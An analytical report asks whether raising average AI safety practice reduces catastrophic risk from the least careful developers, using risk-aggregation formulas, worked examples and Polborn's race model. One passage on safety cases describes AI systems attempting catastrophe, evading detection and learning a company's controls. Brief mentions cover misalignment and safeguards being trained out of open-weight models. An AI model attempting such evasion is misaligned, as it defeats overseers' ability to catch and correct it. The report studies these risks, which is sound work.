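# Does raising average AI safety practice reduce catastrophic risk from the least careful developers?

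## The question, the sceptical answer and four indirect effects

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ considerably in how careful they are. Some test new models for dangerous abilities before release, block requests for help with weapons, guard the models against theft, and occasionally hold back a release because a test went badly. Others do little of this. The more careful companies, government institutes and academic researchers publish safety methods and commitments, partly in the hope that other developers will adopt them. People disagree about whether this makes a catastrophe less likely, because the developers who adopt a safety method may well be the ones who already wanted to be safe.

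Suppose a leading company finds a way to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and publishes the method. Five other companies adopt it, and two never look at it. One view is that the chance of a catastrophe has hardly changed, since anyone who wants the weapon will go to one of the two. Another is that it must have fallen a little, since five companies are now less likely to contribute to a disaster, and their example may in time influence the other two. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, gives its own account of having a similar influence. It says that after it built classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) against chemical and biological weapons, some other companies put similar ones in place.

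### Terms

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or 100 billion US dollars in losses, up to the loss of human control over AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used those two figures in a Delphi study, in which 272 AI experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave anonymous ratings with their reasons, read one another's, and could then change their minds. A risk could also reach the top of the scale through civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms.

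The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carry on as they do now. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers are averages of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also concede that the thresholds for catastrophe may not be equally severe, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. The financial threshold looks low too, since equating 100 billion dollars with a million deaths values each death at 100,000 dollars.

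"Catastrophic" covers events of very different sizes, and the size affects who could cause one. Many developers might do $100 billion worth of damage, but far fewer could build a system that escapes human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and attaches no number to the term.

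Carefulness is how far a developer's actual practice lowers the chance that its systems cause a catastrophe. Practice includes testing, safeguards, security and the willingness to delay, but not what a company publishes. A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures remain voluntary, and a company can have a good framework and poor practice.

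The distribution of carefulness is how developers are spread from the least careful to the most careful. Its average, width and lower end can change separately. The least careful developers are those at the lower end, whatever their motive. Diffusion is the spread of safety methods, commitments and norms from developers that have them to those that do not. If, with invented scores out of ten, the leading company in the example is at 8, the five adopters are at 4 and the remaining two are at 1, the average is 3.75. If the published method raises each of the five adopters to 6, the average rises to 5, but the bottom two stay at 1 and the field becomes more spread out.

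A careless developer may or may not be a powerful one, so this report uses separate terms for capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer is a company that builds such systems. A model can drop out of the frontier within a year while remaining as able to do harm as it was at release. A mid-tier developer is one behind the frontier that is neither hostile to safety practice nor a leader in it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards out of it.

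### Two meanings of "tail"

In statistics, a tail is the thin end of a distribution. People who argue about AI risk use the word for two things. Sometimes they mean the lower end of the distribution of developers, the two companies that never looked at the method. At other times they mean rare and extreme outcomes. Most AI failures do little harm, a few do a great deal, and a very few would be catastrophes.

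The worst outcomes may come mostly from the least careful developers, but this is an empirical claim and could be false. A very careless developer with weak models might have frequent small accidents and never be able to cause a large one. A careful company at the frontier runs the most capable systems, often before anyone has experience with them, and a rare lapse there might do more harm than years of carelessness elsewhere. The claim would be much more plausible if skipping tests helped careless companies reach the frontier first. It would also be more plausible if careless developers released capable open-weight models, because anyone could then use models that had been developed carelessly. Whether the claim is true depends on how capable the least careful developers are and whether one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

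### The sceptical view

The sceptical case draws on premises that many non-sceptics accept. One is that a few actors, or even one, can cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example of a research team that releases an AI system with biological research abilities because it expects the system to speed up medicine. If one team out of many thinks the benefits exceed the danger, it can act alone, and the "least risk-averse research group" may decide the outcome for everyone. AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, makes a similar point about AI deployment in general: a minority of decision-makers may be enough, perhaps a single one with good intentions. On this view, total risk follows a weakest-link rule, in which the least careful actor alone sets it, rather than an adding-up rule, in which each developer contributes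 its own separate chance of catastrophe.

Substitution makes the outlook worse for deliberate misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that reducing misuse meaningfully requires all frontier developers to put the necessary protections in place, because an adversary can otherwise switch to a less secure system. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of that framework, raises a similar concern that other actors might still deploy dangerous systems even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own. The method of the company in the example therefore protects the public only to the extent that malicious users cannot switch to another system, and they can switch to those of the two companies that never adopted it.

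Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something changes drastically, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. Even if every powerful actor held back, this would only delay the disaster, because weaker and weaker actors would become able to cause it. His example was Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders, he wrote, openly disdained talk of safety. He concluded that careful developers would have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. That conclusion depends on his premise that one failure kills everybody, but his argument that other developers will catch up doesn't depend on it. Publishing a safety method does nothing to slow them down.

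Diffusion might also do harm. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic warns that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while rivals press on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An expensive safety method could have a similar but smaller effect, slowing careful companies enough that they lose their position at the front. Cheap, partial methods have a different drawback, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls a "dangerous valley". A developer bears only part of the harm its system might do, so a partial improvement can make the system safe enough for the developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for the release to be good for society. Without the improvement, the developer might not have released it.

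Together, these points make a strong sceptical case. The spread of better safety practice improves developers who were contributing a modest share of the risk, but it doesn't reach those who contribute most of it, and it may give them a competitive advantage. Average practice could therefore improve for years without changing the chance of catastrophe. Sceptics can still accept that better practice prevents fraud, leaks and other ordinary harm.

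Rob Wiblin stated nearly all of the sceptical argument in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from July 2025. He worried that Anthropic would develop good techniques and several companies would copy them to a reasonable extent, but the worst frontier AI would decide the outcome anyway. He raised this as an interviewer, and went on to agree that it may be easier to tell a story in which the work helps. Google DeepMind and Anthropic cite the same premises as reasons for regulation and industry-wide action. Of the people named here, Yudkowsky comes closest to holding the sceptical conclusion.

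### Four indirect effects

People who think diffusion is worthwhile can accept that the two companies will never read the method. They argue that adoption by the others changes the two companies' situation or how much damage they can do. Holden Karnofsky, Wiblin's guest, makes parts of this argument. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder, an interest he declares.

Better practice ought to prevent some accidents at mid-tier developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not help much unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. If an accident at a mid-tier company can grow into a catastrophe, then getting these companies to use the methods that already exist lowers total catastrophic risk directly. It would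 reduce the risk from the least careful developers only if they depended on the mid-tier in some way. They might build on mid-tier models, or they might try to steal them, in which case tighter security at the mid-tier company would keep a capable system out of their hands. A safety method might also become a default setting in tools that everybody uses, so that developers adopt it without having to choose it.

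Wide adoption may also raise the legal standard of care, the level of precaution that the law expects. In negligence law, a defendant is liable for harm caused by failing to meet that standard, and a company that skipped a precaution all its competitors take would have to justify the omission. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts look to reasonable practice rather than merely common practice. A voluntary document such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, could then influence a court even if no regulation required companies to follow it. Liability deters a careless developer only if some court has power over it, it has assets to lose, and its managers think about a lawsuit before an accident happens. Damages for a catastrophe might also exceed what a company could pay, which would weaken the deterrent in the cases that matter most.

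A norm cascade is the phase in which enough actors follow a norm that others join to avoid standing out. Karnofsky's model for it is farm animal welfare. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains one after another to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs, and once what he calls the "domino effect" had started, companies agreed very quickly. He puts adherence at about half, maybe more. He says the campaign worked because the measure was cheap for the companies, and he expects AI companies to resist more. A cascade would reach the least careful developers if they minded standing out, which requires employees, customers or journalists whose opinion can hurt them, and if they kept their pledges. Companies can also copy weaker practices. Staff at GovAI, an AI governance institute, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would treat a revision of Anthropic's policy as an excuse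 to weaken their own commitments.

The remaining effect is that as more developers adopt a norm, fewer stay outside it, so malicious users have fewer developers to turn to and governments have fewer companies to watch. The adopters also hold a larger share of the models, money and computing power with which to defend everyone else. Karnofsky relies on this last point. He expects a side with 90% of the resources, or even 70%, to win, much as police keep order although criminals face fewer constraints. The argument requires that the outsiders be weaker than the adopters and stay behind them (if they are not behind, he says, "then we do have a problem"), and that defence be roughly as easy as attack. Wiblin's counterexample was biological weapons, where a small attacker may be able to do damage that a large defender cannot undo. Karnofsky allowed that this was possible in theory and said that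 it had not happened. Open-weight models also weaken the argument, since a single capable one outside the norm may serve every malicious user.

### Why developers are careless

Each of these effects depends on why a developer is careless. Some developers don't know that a risk exists, or have misjudged it. AI Safety Fundamentals points out that the arguments for AI risk are complicated and concern events that have never happened, which makes an honest mistake easy. Published methods with supporting evidence would give these developers what they lack. Other developers know about the risk but find the precaution too expensive. Karnofsky's main hope for them is that a company can work on a measure in-house until it is cheap and practical enough for competitors to accept. He says this is probably the work open to him at Anthropic that excites him most, partly because he enjoys taking an idea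 and fixing its problems.

Competitive pressure is harder to change. If the prize goes to whoever is first, a developer that is behind has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, and it may reason that its own rushed system would at least be less dangerous than a rival's. The spread of safety practices might help if rivals adopted the same measure at about the same time, since none of them would then fall behind by adopting it. It would have little effect on a developer that doubts the others will do so.

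Karnofsky thinks that too many companies race because they do not believe the danger is real, and that some people may be content with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the world if it comes with a one-in-ten chance of owning the most successful business in history. Evidence from tests and real incidents might persuade the disbelievers. A safety method seems unlikely to influence someone who understands the odds and accepts them, and a developer that wants to cause harm will ignore the method or study it for weaknesses.

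One developer can be careless for several of these reasons at once, and the reasons are hard to tell apart from outside. The mix of reasons also changes over time. Wiblin observed that around 2019 to 2021 the field consisted of a few companies whose leaders worried about the technology, so restraint by one might have led the others to follow. Since then some of those companies have changed, and many newcomers have no interest in such concerns. Karnofsky agreed that the field had shifted in this direction but doubted that it had shifted so far, because he thinks some of the early leaders who claimed to care about safety never wanted to slow down.

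## How the spread of carefulness changes total risk

Whether it matters that the field has filled up with less concerned companies depends on how the risks from separate developers combine. Economists who study computer security face a similar problem, because the reliability of a shared system depends on many people's efforts. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes three ways that individual efforts can determine reliability. Under "total effort", reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts; under "weakest link", on the smallest effort; and under "best shot", on the largest. A rise in average effort is certain to help only under total effort. Under weakest link, it helps only if the smallest effort also rises.

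How the spread of carefulness changes total risk depends on the type of danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI dangers into misuse (a user deliberately directs a system to cause harm), misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks (harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault).

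### Misuse and substitution

Misuse comes closest to the weakest-link rule because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and Google DeepMind point out, an attacker can switch to a less protected model. But that model must also be good enough for the job. A chatbot with no safeguards and no useful knowledge of virology can't replace a well-guarded one that has it. The weakest link is therefore the least protected model above a level of ability that depends on the kind of attack.

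Some attackers who are refused by one model may not try another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that would-be attackers spread themselves evenly over ten equally capable models, and that eight developers block 99% of attempts while two block none. If nobody who is refused tries another model, about 21% of the attackers get help. If half of those refused move to one of the two unprotected models, about 60% get help. If all of them move, every attacker gets help and the eight developers' safeguards only delay them. The safeguards help to the extent that attackers give up, don't know where else to look, or attract attention while looking. Those attackers are probably the less competent ones, so the safeguards may prevent a larger share of ordinary crimes than of catastrophes.

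### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents and loss of control follow the adding-up rule, at least roughly. If a company loses control of its own system, the safeguards on a competitor's system don't prevent it. Write pᵢ for the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe over some period. The developer avoids one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance that all of them avoid one is the product of these probabilities, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

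1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means "multiply over all developers". When the chances are small, the result is close to their plain sum. Two developers at 1% each give 1.99%.

If total risk is the sum of each developer's contribution, every improvement reduces it, but by no more than the improving developer was contributing. Adding up risks this way therefore supports raising the average less than it seems to. If a few developers contribute nearly all of the risk, improvements by the others barely reduce the total, almost as if only the least careful developer mattered.

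### Races with a single winner

By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, describes a race that one developer wins outright, after which only the winner's safety level affects whether there is a disaster. Each of the n competitors chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents how likely they are to avoid disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains that more safety means slower development.

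If only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe, total risk is an average of the developers' separate risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. A company's carefulness makes no difference if it can't win, whether it is a very careless company at the back of the field or a mid-tier one. The weighting therefore doesn't automatically support sceptics of raising average practice, but it does if carelessness makes a developer faster. Google DeepMind warns about this case, saying that restraint by others may not accomplish much if an incautious developer races ahead.

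*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also ties the danger to the leader. It models two firms and a safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared. The threshold rises at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond it, so a firm that trails adds no risk until it takes the lead. (How firms adjust their speed and care to one another is a question for game theory.)

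Defence may follow the best-shot rule, under which only the best effort counts. Google DeepMind suggests using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. If one capable company does this well, the infrastructure is safer no matter which model an attacker uses. A wide spread in carefulness between developers would do no harm here and might help.

### A worked example

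An example with invented numbers shows how much the spread can matter under the adding-up rule. Let a developer at care 0 have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and let each further unit of care cut the chance tenfold, so that care 1 means 1%, care 2 means 0.1% and care 3 means 0.01%. There are ten developers. Six stand at care 3, two at 1 and two at 0, so the average is 2. The careful six contribute 0.06 percentage points between them, the middle two contribute 2 points and the worst two 20 points, which add up to about 22.1%. (The exact formula gives 20.7%, because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one developer causes a catastrophe. The figures below are sums, which are easier to follow.)

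Suppose someone can divide three extra units of care among the developers in any way, which always raises the average by 0.3. If every developer gets 0.3, total risk falls to 11.1%. Giving the six careful developers 0.5 each reduces it only to 22.0%, while giving the middle two 1.5 each brings it to 20.1% and giving the worst two 1.5 each brings it to 2.7%. The best division raises the worst two to care 1, level with the middle two, and shares the remaining unit among all four, for a total of 2.3%. Under these assumptions, a small amount of extra care always reduces total risk most when it goes to whichever developer currently contributes the most risk.

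A less spread-out group with the same average is much safer from the start. With two developers at care 3, six at 2 and two at 1, the average is again 2, but the total risk is only 2.6%. Someone who knew only the average could not tell this group from one with more than eight times the risk.

The sceptical view is partly right. If the two least careful developers never respond to anything, the total risk is still 20% even when the other eight are perfectly careful. But if those two each gained just 0.05 units of care, perhaps because a customer asked awkward questions or a tool came with a safer default setting, the total would fall by about 2.2 points, more than if the middle two became perfectly safe. So in this example the case for diffusion depends almost entirely on whether it improves the worst two at all, and that improvement could be small enough to go unnoticed.

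These results also depend on how steeply risk falls with care, and nobody knows this for AI. If each unit only halved the chance, the same ten developers would start at 37.5%. The same three units would then remove 12.9 percentage points if given to the worst two developers, 6.5 if given to the middle two and 7.0 if shared among all ten. Giving them to the worst two would still reduce risk the most, but the other choices would now be worthwhile too. If each unit removed a fixed number of percentage points, it would make no difference who received the three units, and the average would be all we needed to know. The sceptical argument therefore depends both on there being a careless minority and on care reducing risk multiplicatively, so that a careless developer is many times as dangerous as a careful one.

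### Capability and care together

So far the example has treated all ten developers as equally capable. Suppose instead that the worst two have weak models, which makes them a hundred times less dangerous at any level of care. The total risk then starts at 2.3%, mostly from the middle two. Improving the middle two by 1.5 each cuts the total to 0.3%, whereas the same improvement at the worst two only cuts it to 2.1%. Spreading safety practices to willing mid-tier developers, which hardly mattered when all ten were equally capable, now removes most of the risk.

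The careful developers might have the strongest models. If the careful six are a hundred times more dangerous at any level of care than previously assumed, while the worst two still have weak models, the total risk is 8.2%, and the careful six account for 6 percentage points of it. In that case, the best of the simple options is to help the careful six or everyone at once.

| Where three units of care go | All equally capable | Worst two have weak models | Worst two weak, careful six very strong |
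|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (starting total) | 22.1% | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| All ten, 0.3 each | 11.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Careful six, 0.5 each | 22.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Middle two, 1.5 each | 20.1% | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Worst two, 1.5 each | 2.7% | 2.1% | 8.0% |

The average carefulness and its spread are the same in every column. Only the relationship between capability and care changes, and this determines whether the sceptics or their opponents are right about the middle two developers. Spreading care evenly halves the risk in every column, so it would be a reasonable policy for someone who didn't know which column describes the real world, provided that every developer accepted its share, though the sceptics object that the worst two won't accept theirs.

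Capability can also change quickly, which makes it risky to rely on the middle column. A weak developer may copy a stronger one's methods, steal its model, or build on a capable open-weight model. If the worst two caught up with everyone else without becoming more careful, the total would rise from 2.3% back to 22.1%. If the middle two had already become more careful, it would rise from 0.3% to 20.1%. Improving the middle two would have kept the total low for as long as the worst two stayed weak, and that time might be valuable in itself.

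### The shape of the distribution and the number of developers

In a larger or less familiar field, nobody knows how careful each developer is, but we can still estimate how careless the worst one is likely to be. Suppose that carefulness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If ten developers are drawn independently from it, the least careful will on average be 1.54 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) below the mean. With a hundred developers, the least careful will on average be 2.51 below. If a standard deviation equals one unit of care in the worked example, the worst of a hundred is about nine times as dangerous as the worst of ten.

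Raising average carefulness raises the lower end by the same amount only if the spread stays the same. If the average rises by 0.3 units while the standard deviation grows by 0.2, the expected carefulness of the least careful of ten developers barely changes. The spread can easily grow when the more careful developers adopt new methods fastest.

Real developers need not follow a bell curve. Here are four shapes, all with the same average and the same standard deviation:

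| Shape | Expected worst of 10 | Expected worst of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 below the average | 2.51 below |
| Two clusters (80% at 0.5 above the average, 20% at 2 below) | 1.73 below | 2.00 below |
| Heavier lower tail (thinning exponentially) | 1.93 below | 4.19 below |
| Rare outliers (98% just above the average, 2% at 7 below) | 1.16 below | 6.05 below |

If developers fall into two clusters, one careful and one careless, a growing field soon includes somebody from the careless cluster. After that, more entrants don't make the worst developer any worse, although under the adding-up rule they still add risk. If careless developers are instead rare outliers, a field of ten probably includes none of them and looks safer than one where carefulness is normally distributed, but a field of a hundred very probably includes at least one. Studying only the ten best-known companies would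 give no warning of it.

If developers fall into two clusters, one careful and one careless, policy needs to find what would move a developer from the careless cluster to the careful one, and gradual improvement within the careful cluster does little to reduce risk. If carefulness varies smoothly, with many developers in between, there is no obvious point where the influence of better practice should stop, and the sceptics' division of developers into willing adopters and hopeless cases is less accurate.

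Under the adding-up rule, the number of developers matters even if all of them are equally careful. Ten developers with a 1% chance each give a total of 9.6%, and a hundred give 63%. Halving each developer's chance leaves the total almost unchanged if the number of developers doubles. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives reasons to expect that number to grow. Once a powerful system exists, its creators have an incentive to sell copies, and other research groups have strong intellectual and economic incentives to reproduce what it can do. Making powerful systems easier to build may therefore cancel the benefit of a rise in average care, even if no existing developer becomes less careful.

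### The unilateralist's curse

A larger number of developers also raises risk when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who can each take some action alone, and who each want to take it only if it serves the common good. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error. If the true value is negative, most of them will probably hold back, but the action goes ahead if even one person overestimates it enough. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of people and p is each one's chance of making it. This is the adding-up formula with identical developers.

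Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose true value is −1, where each person's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate is right, but the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. The paper cites Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, as a real example. Many people could have done so, and he thought that a few rabbits would do little harm.

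The release of an open-weight model with dangerous abilities fits the description fairly well, since one release is enough and nobody can take it back. The spread of safety knowledge might help more with this kind of carelessness than the sceptics expect. If better tests and published evidence halved everyone's errors, the chance that at least one of the ten developers in the case above goes ahead would fall from 82% to about 21%. If two of the ten ignored the evidence and kept their old errors, it would still fall to about 41%. This assumes that those two were no worse at judging than the rest to begin with, which is optimistic. A developer that refuses to look at safety tests is probably already inclined to think its model harmless, and in that case most of the benefit disappears.

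Sharing evidence is one of three remedies that Bostrom and colleagues discuss. Another is for each person to be more cautious than their own estimate suggests, because their decision only matters if everyone else has decided against acting. If the true value is normally distributed around zero and the errors are as before, the best rule for two people is to act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four people the threshold is 1. The third remedy is to defer to the group, for instance by following a majority vote, even while privately disagreeing. As a precedent, they describe the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974 and kept until the Asilomar conference drew up guidelines in February 1975.

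All of these depend on people who care about the common good and are willing to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations considering a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless, and the four cannot bind it. The reverse problem arises when a good outcome needs everyone's participation, because a single member can then spoil it. An industry-wide pause on AI development could fail in both ways, as one developer with an unusually low estimate of the danger could end it.

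The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action is a problem. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right against the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independent action was useful to them. I think the essay's kind of evidence matters less for catastrophes than for most initiatives, because a good record over many small, recoverable actions is weak evidence about an action that could kill millions of people and that no later success could make up for.

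### Correlated risks and near misses

The adding-up formula assumes that developers' catastrophes are independent, and they probably aren't. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that systems built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities and fail in the same ways. It found only six papers connecting the two fields on the theme that systems that are each safe alone may not be safe together.

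If each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe stays fixed, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated their failures are. It lies between the largest individual chance and the sum of them all, or between 10% and 22.1% in the worked example. It is 10% when failures overlap completely, so that no developer fails unless the worst one does too. In that case the weakest-link rule replaces the adding-up rule, and improving the middle two developers does not reduce the total.

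But the separate chances may not stay fixed, because developers who share a safety method also share its flaws. If the careful six all rely on the same method, and there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw which would drop them all from care 3 to care 1, their combined contribution roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12 percentage points. That increase is small in this example, but it would be much larger if the careful developers also had the most capable systems. Spreading several different methods would be safer than spreading one, for the same reason that Google DeepMind recommends combining misuse detection methods whose failures are not closely related.

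Some dangers come from the combined actions of several developers. *ARCHES* describes a hypothetical case in which one group runs a powerful AI system that is not yet dangerous because it lacks some key ability. Another group then publishes an open-source algorithm, which the system finds and uses to acquire that ability. Neither group has built an uncontrollable system on its own, and each might have passed a reasonable safety test the day before. No pᵢ in the formula covers this structural risk, and higher average care would reduce it only if care included thinking about what other developers are doing.

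Near misses work in the other direction, since they give people a chance to react before a catastrophe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for a single company that runs many AI systems, any of which might attempt something catastrophic. They reject it as naive, partly because the company would see failed attempts and respond. If it shut everything down after the first attempt it caught, a catastrophe would happen only if some attempt succeeded before any was caught. Treating attempts as independent, they put the chance of that, given that attempts occur, at P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught, fifty attempts with no reaction would give a 39% chance of catastrophe, while the shutdown policy would limit it to 10% however many attempts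 there were. They add that the attempts are not independent, because a system that fails without being caught may learn about the company's controls. Many systems might also misbehave at once, leaving no time to respond.

For this to extend from one company to an industry, the developer that has the near miss must notice it and tell the others, and they must be willing to change course. Better monitoring at mid-tier companies would make near misses more likely to be noticed. If it raised the chance of catching an attempt from 9% to 19%, the 10% limit would fall to 5%, and every developer that took the warning seriously would benefit. The chance of catastrophe at a developer that ignores other companies' near misses would not change.

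## Game-theory models of how developers respond to one another

In the worked examples above, each developer's level of care changed only when the example raised it. Real developers also respond to one another. A company may take more care when its rivals do, because its own effort is then less likely to be wasted, or it may take less, because careful rivals are easier to beat. A game-theory model of such a situation specifies what each player gets from every combination of choices. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice.

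### Matching the weakest contribution

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed contributions to "weakest-link" goods, shared goods for which only the smallest contribution counts. An example is a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. Building higher than the lowest neighbour wastes money, because the water comes in at the lowest point, while building lower than everyone else floods the landowner's own fields along with the rest. Contributions therefore tend to match, and nobody can leave the work to others. According to Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Hirshleifer found that people provide considerably more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good, and argued that they would naturally settle on the best of the possible matching levels.

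If AI safety were like the sea wall, the weakest-link rule would help safety practices spread. The least careful developer would suffer from its own carelessness as much as anyone, so it would have a reason to catch up once it saw that the others were taking safety seriously.

### Polborn's race

Polborn keeps the weakest-link assumption but adds a prize for the winner, and most of the favorable result disappears. His opening example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the ocean. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any such risk. He later accepted a risk below about three in a million.

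In the model, two or more players each develop a version of the same technology. Each chooses a number x between zero and some maximum, where a higher x means less restraint. For AI, x could stand for how much a company lets its system do on its own. The scale has a threshold at an unknown point, and if any player reaches it, all of them suffer a catastrophe. F(x) is the probability that a given x reaches the threshold, so the chance of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x that any player has chosen.

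If no catastrophe happens, the players compete, and less restrained technology is stronger. Player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / Σⱼ xⱼ^α,

where Σ means "add up over all players" and α measures how far strength decides the contest. Against a single rival, a player who is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time if α is 3 and 95% of the time if α is 30.

A catastrophe costs each player 1, and surviving without the prize is worth 0. Winning is worth πᵢ, which can differ between players. Player i's expected payoff is therefore

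Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] · (xᵢ^α / Σⱼ xⱼ^α) · πᵢ − F(x_max).

A player with π = 0.1 accepts at most one percentage point of catastrophe risk for every ten percentage points of chance of winning, and would rather lose safely than take more. Compton's first reaction corresponds to π = 0, which means accepting no catastrophe risk for any chance of winning.

Suppose α is 3 and there are two players, a careful one at x = 1 and another at x = 2. The careful player wins one time in nine. If it moved up to 2, it would win half the time, and the chance of catastrophe wouldn't change, because that depends on the highest x. The same reasoning applies to any player below the highest x, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x, however much they differ in what they want.

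A common level is stable if no player would gain by moving away from it on their own. Moving down never helps, since it lowers the player's chance of winning without making anyone safer. Moving up raises that chance but adds risk, and the loss from the extra risk is the same for everyone. The player with the highest π gains most from the better chance of winning, so if that player would not move up, neither would the others. The stable levels therefore depend only on the most reckless player's preferences.

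Polborn considers a case in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. With two rivals, α = 30 and the more reckless player at π = 0.1, the safest stable level carries a 42% chance of catastrophe. Lowering that player's π to 0.01 would cut the chance to about 7%, but lowering the other player's π to 0.01, or to zero, would leave it at 42%. This result supports the sceptics more strongly than their own argument does. In the previous section's calculations, careful developers stayed careful but failed to reduce the total risk. Here they end up as reckless as the least careful developer, although they would all prefer that everybody held back.

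### Two rivals or many

Polborn finds that more competitors make such a race better, provided that the most reckless player's π is no more than 1. In most problems where each person harms the rest a little, more participants make things worse. Here, adding players shrinks the reward for edging ahead, because a slightly stronger player with many rivals still probably loses. It doesn't shrink the harm a player does to itself by causing a catastrophe, since, in his words, "dead is dead".

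The table gives the lowest stable chance of catastrophe in his example, with the most reckless player's π at 0.1.

| Number of rivals | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Strength is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures apply Polborn's general condition for stability, which requires that no player can gain from either a big jump ahead or a small step. His graphs use a simpler formula that only rules out gains from small steps, and for ten rivals it would give 2.6% and 21%. Two rivals are still the worst case, but having more rivals helps much less than the simpler formula implies, because a player who wouldn't gain by edging ahead of nine others may still gain by leaping ahead of them.

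In the model, developers take risks only because of competition. A developer with no rivals would take no risk, since it wins anyway.

### What the race model leaves out

In Polborn's model, players choose once, at the same time. Maximum recklessness is then always an equilibrium, because a player who expects everyone else to be at the maximum gains nothing by holding back. Polborn notes that if the players move one after another instead, only the best equilibrium remains, and a visibly careful first mover can steer the others to it. Expectations could therefore matter a great deal even in the sceptics' best model. With two rivals and α = 3, a 6.7% chance of catastrophe and the highest chance the technology allows are both equilibria. A shared norm might decide between them, but it can't push the risk below 6.7%.

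Real developers also choose repeatedly, and can respond when a rival loosens its limits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports two results for the two-firm model mentioned earlier, in which the safety threshold rises over time. A high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, and restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide how capable their systems are.

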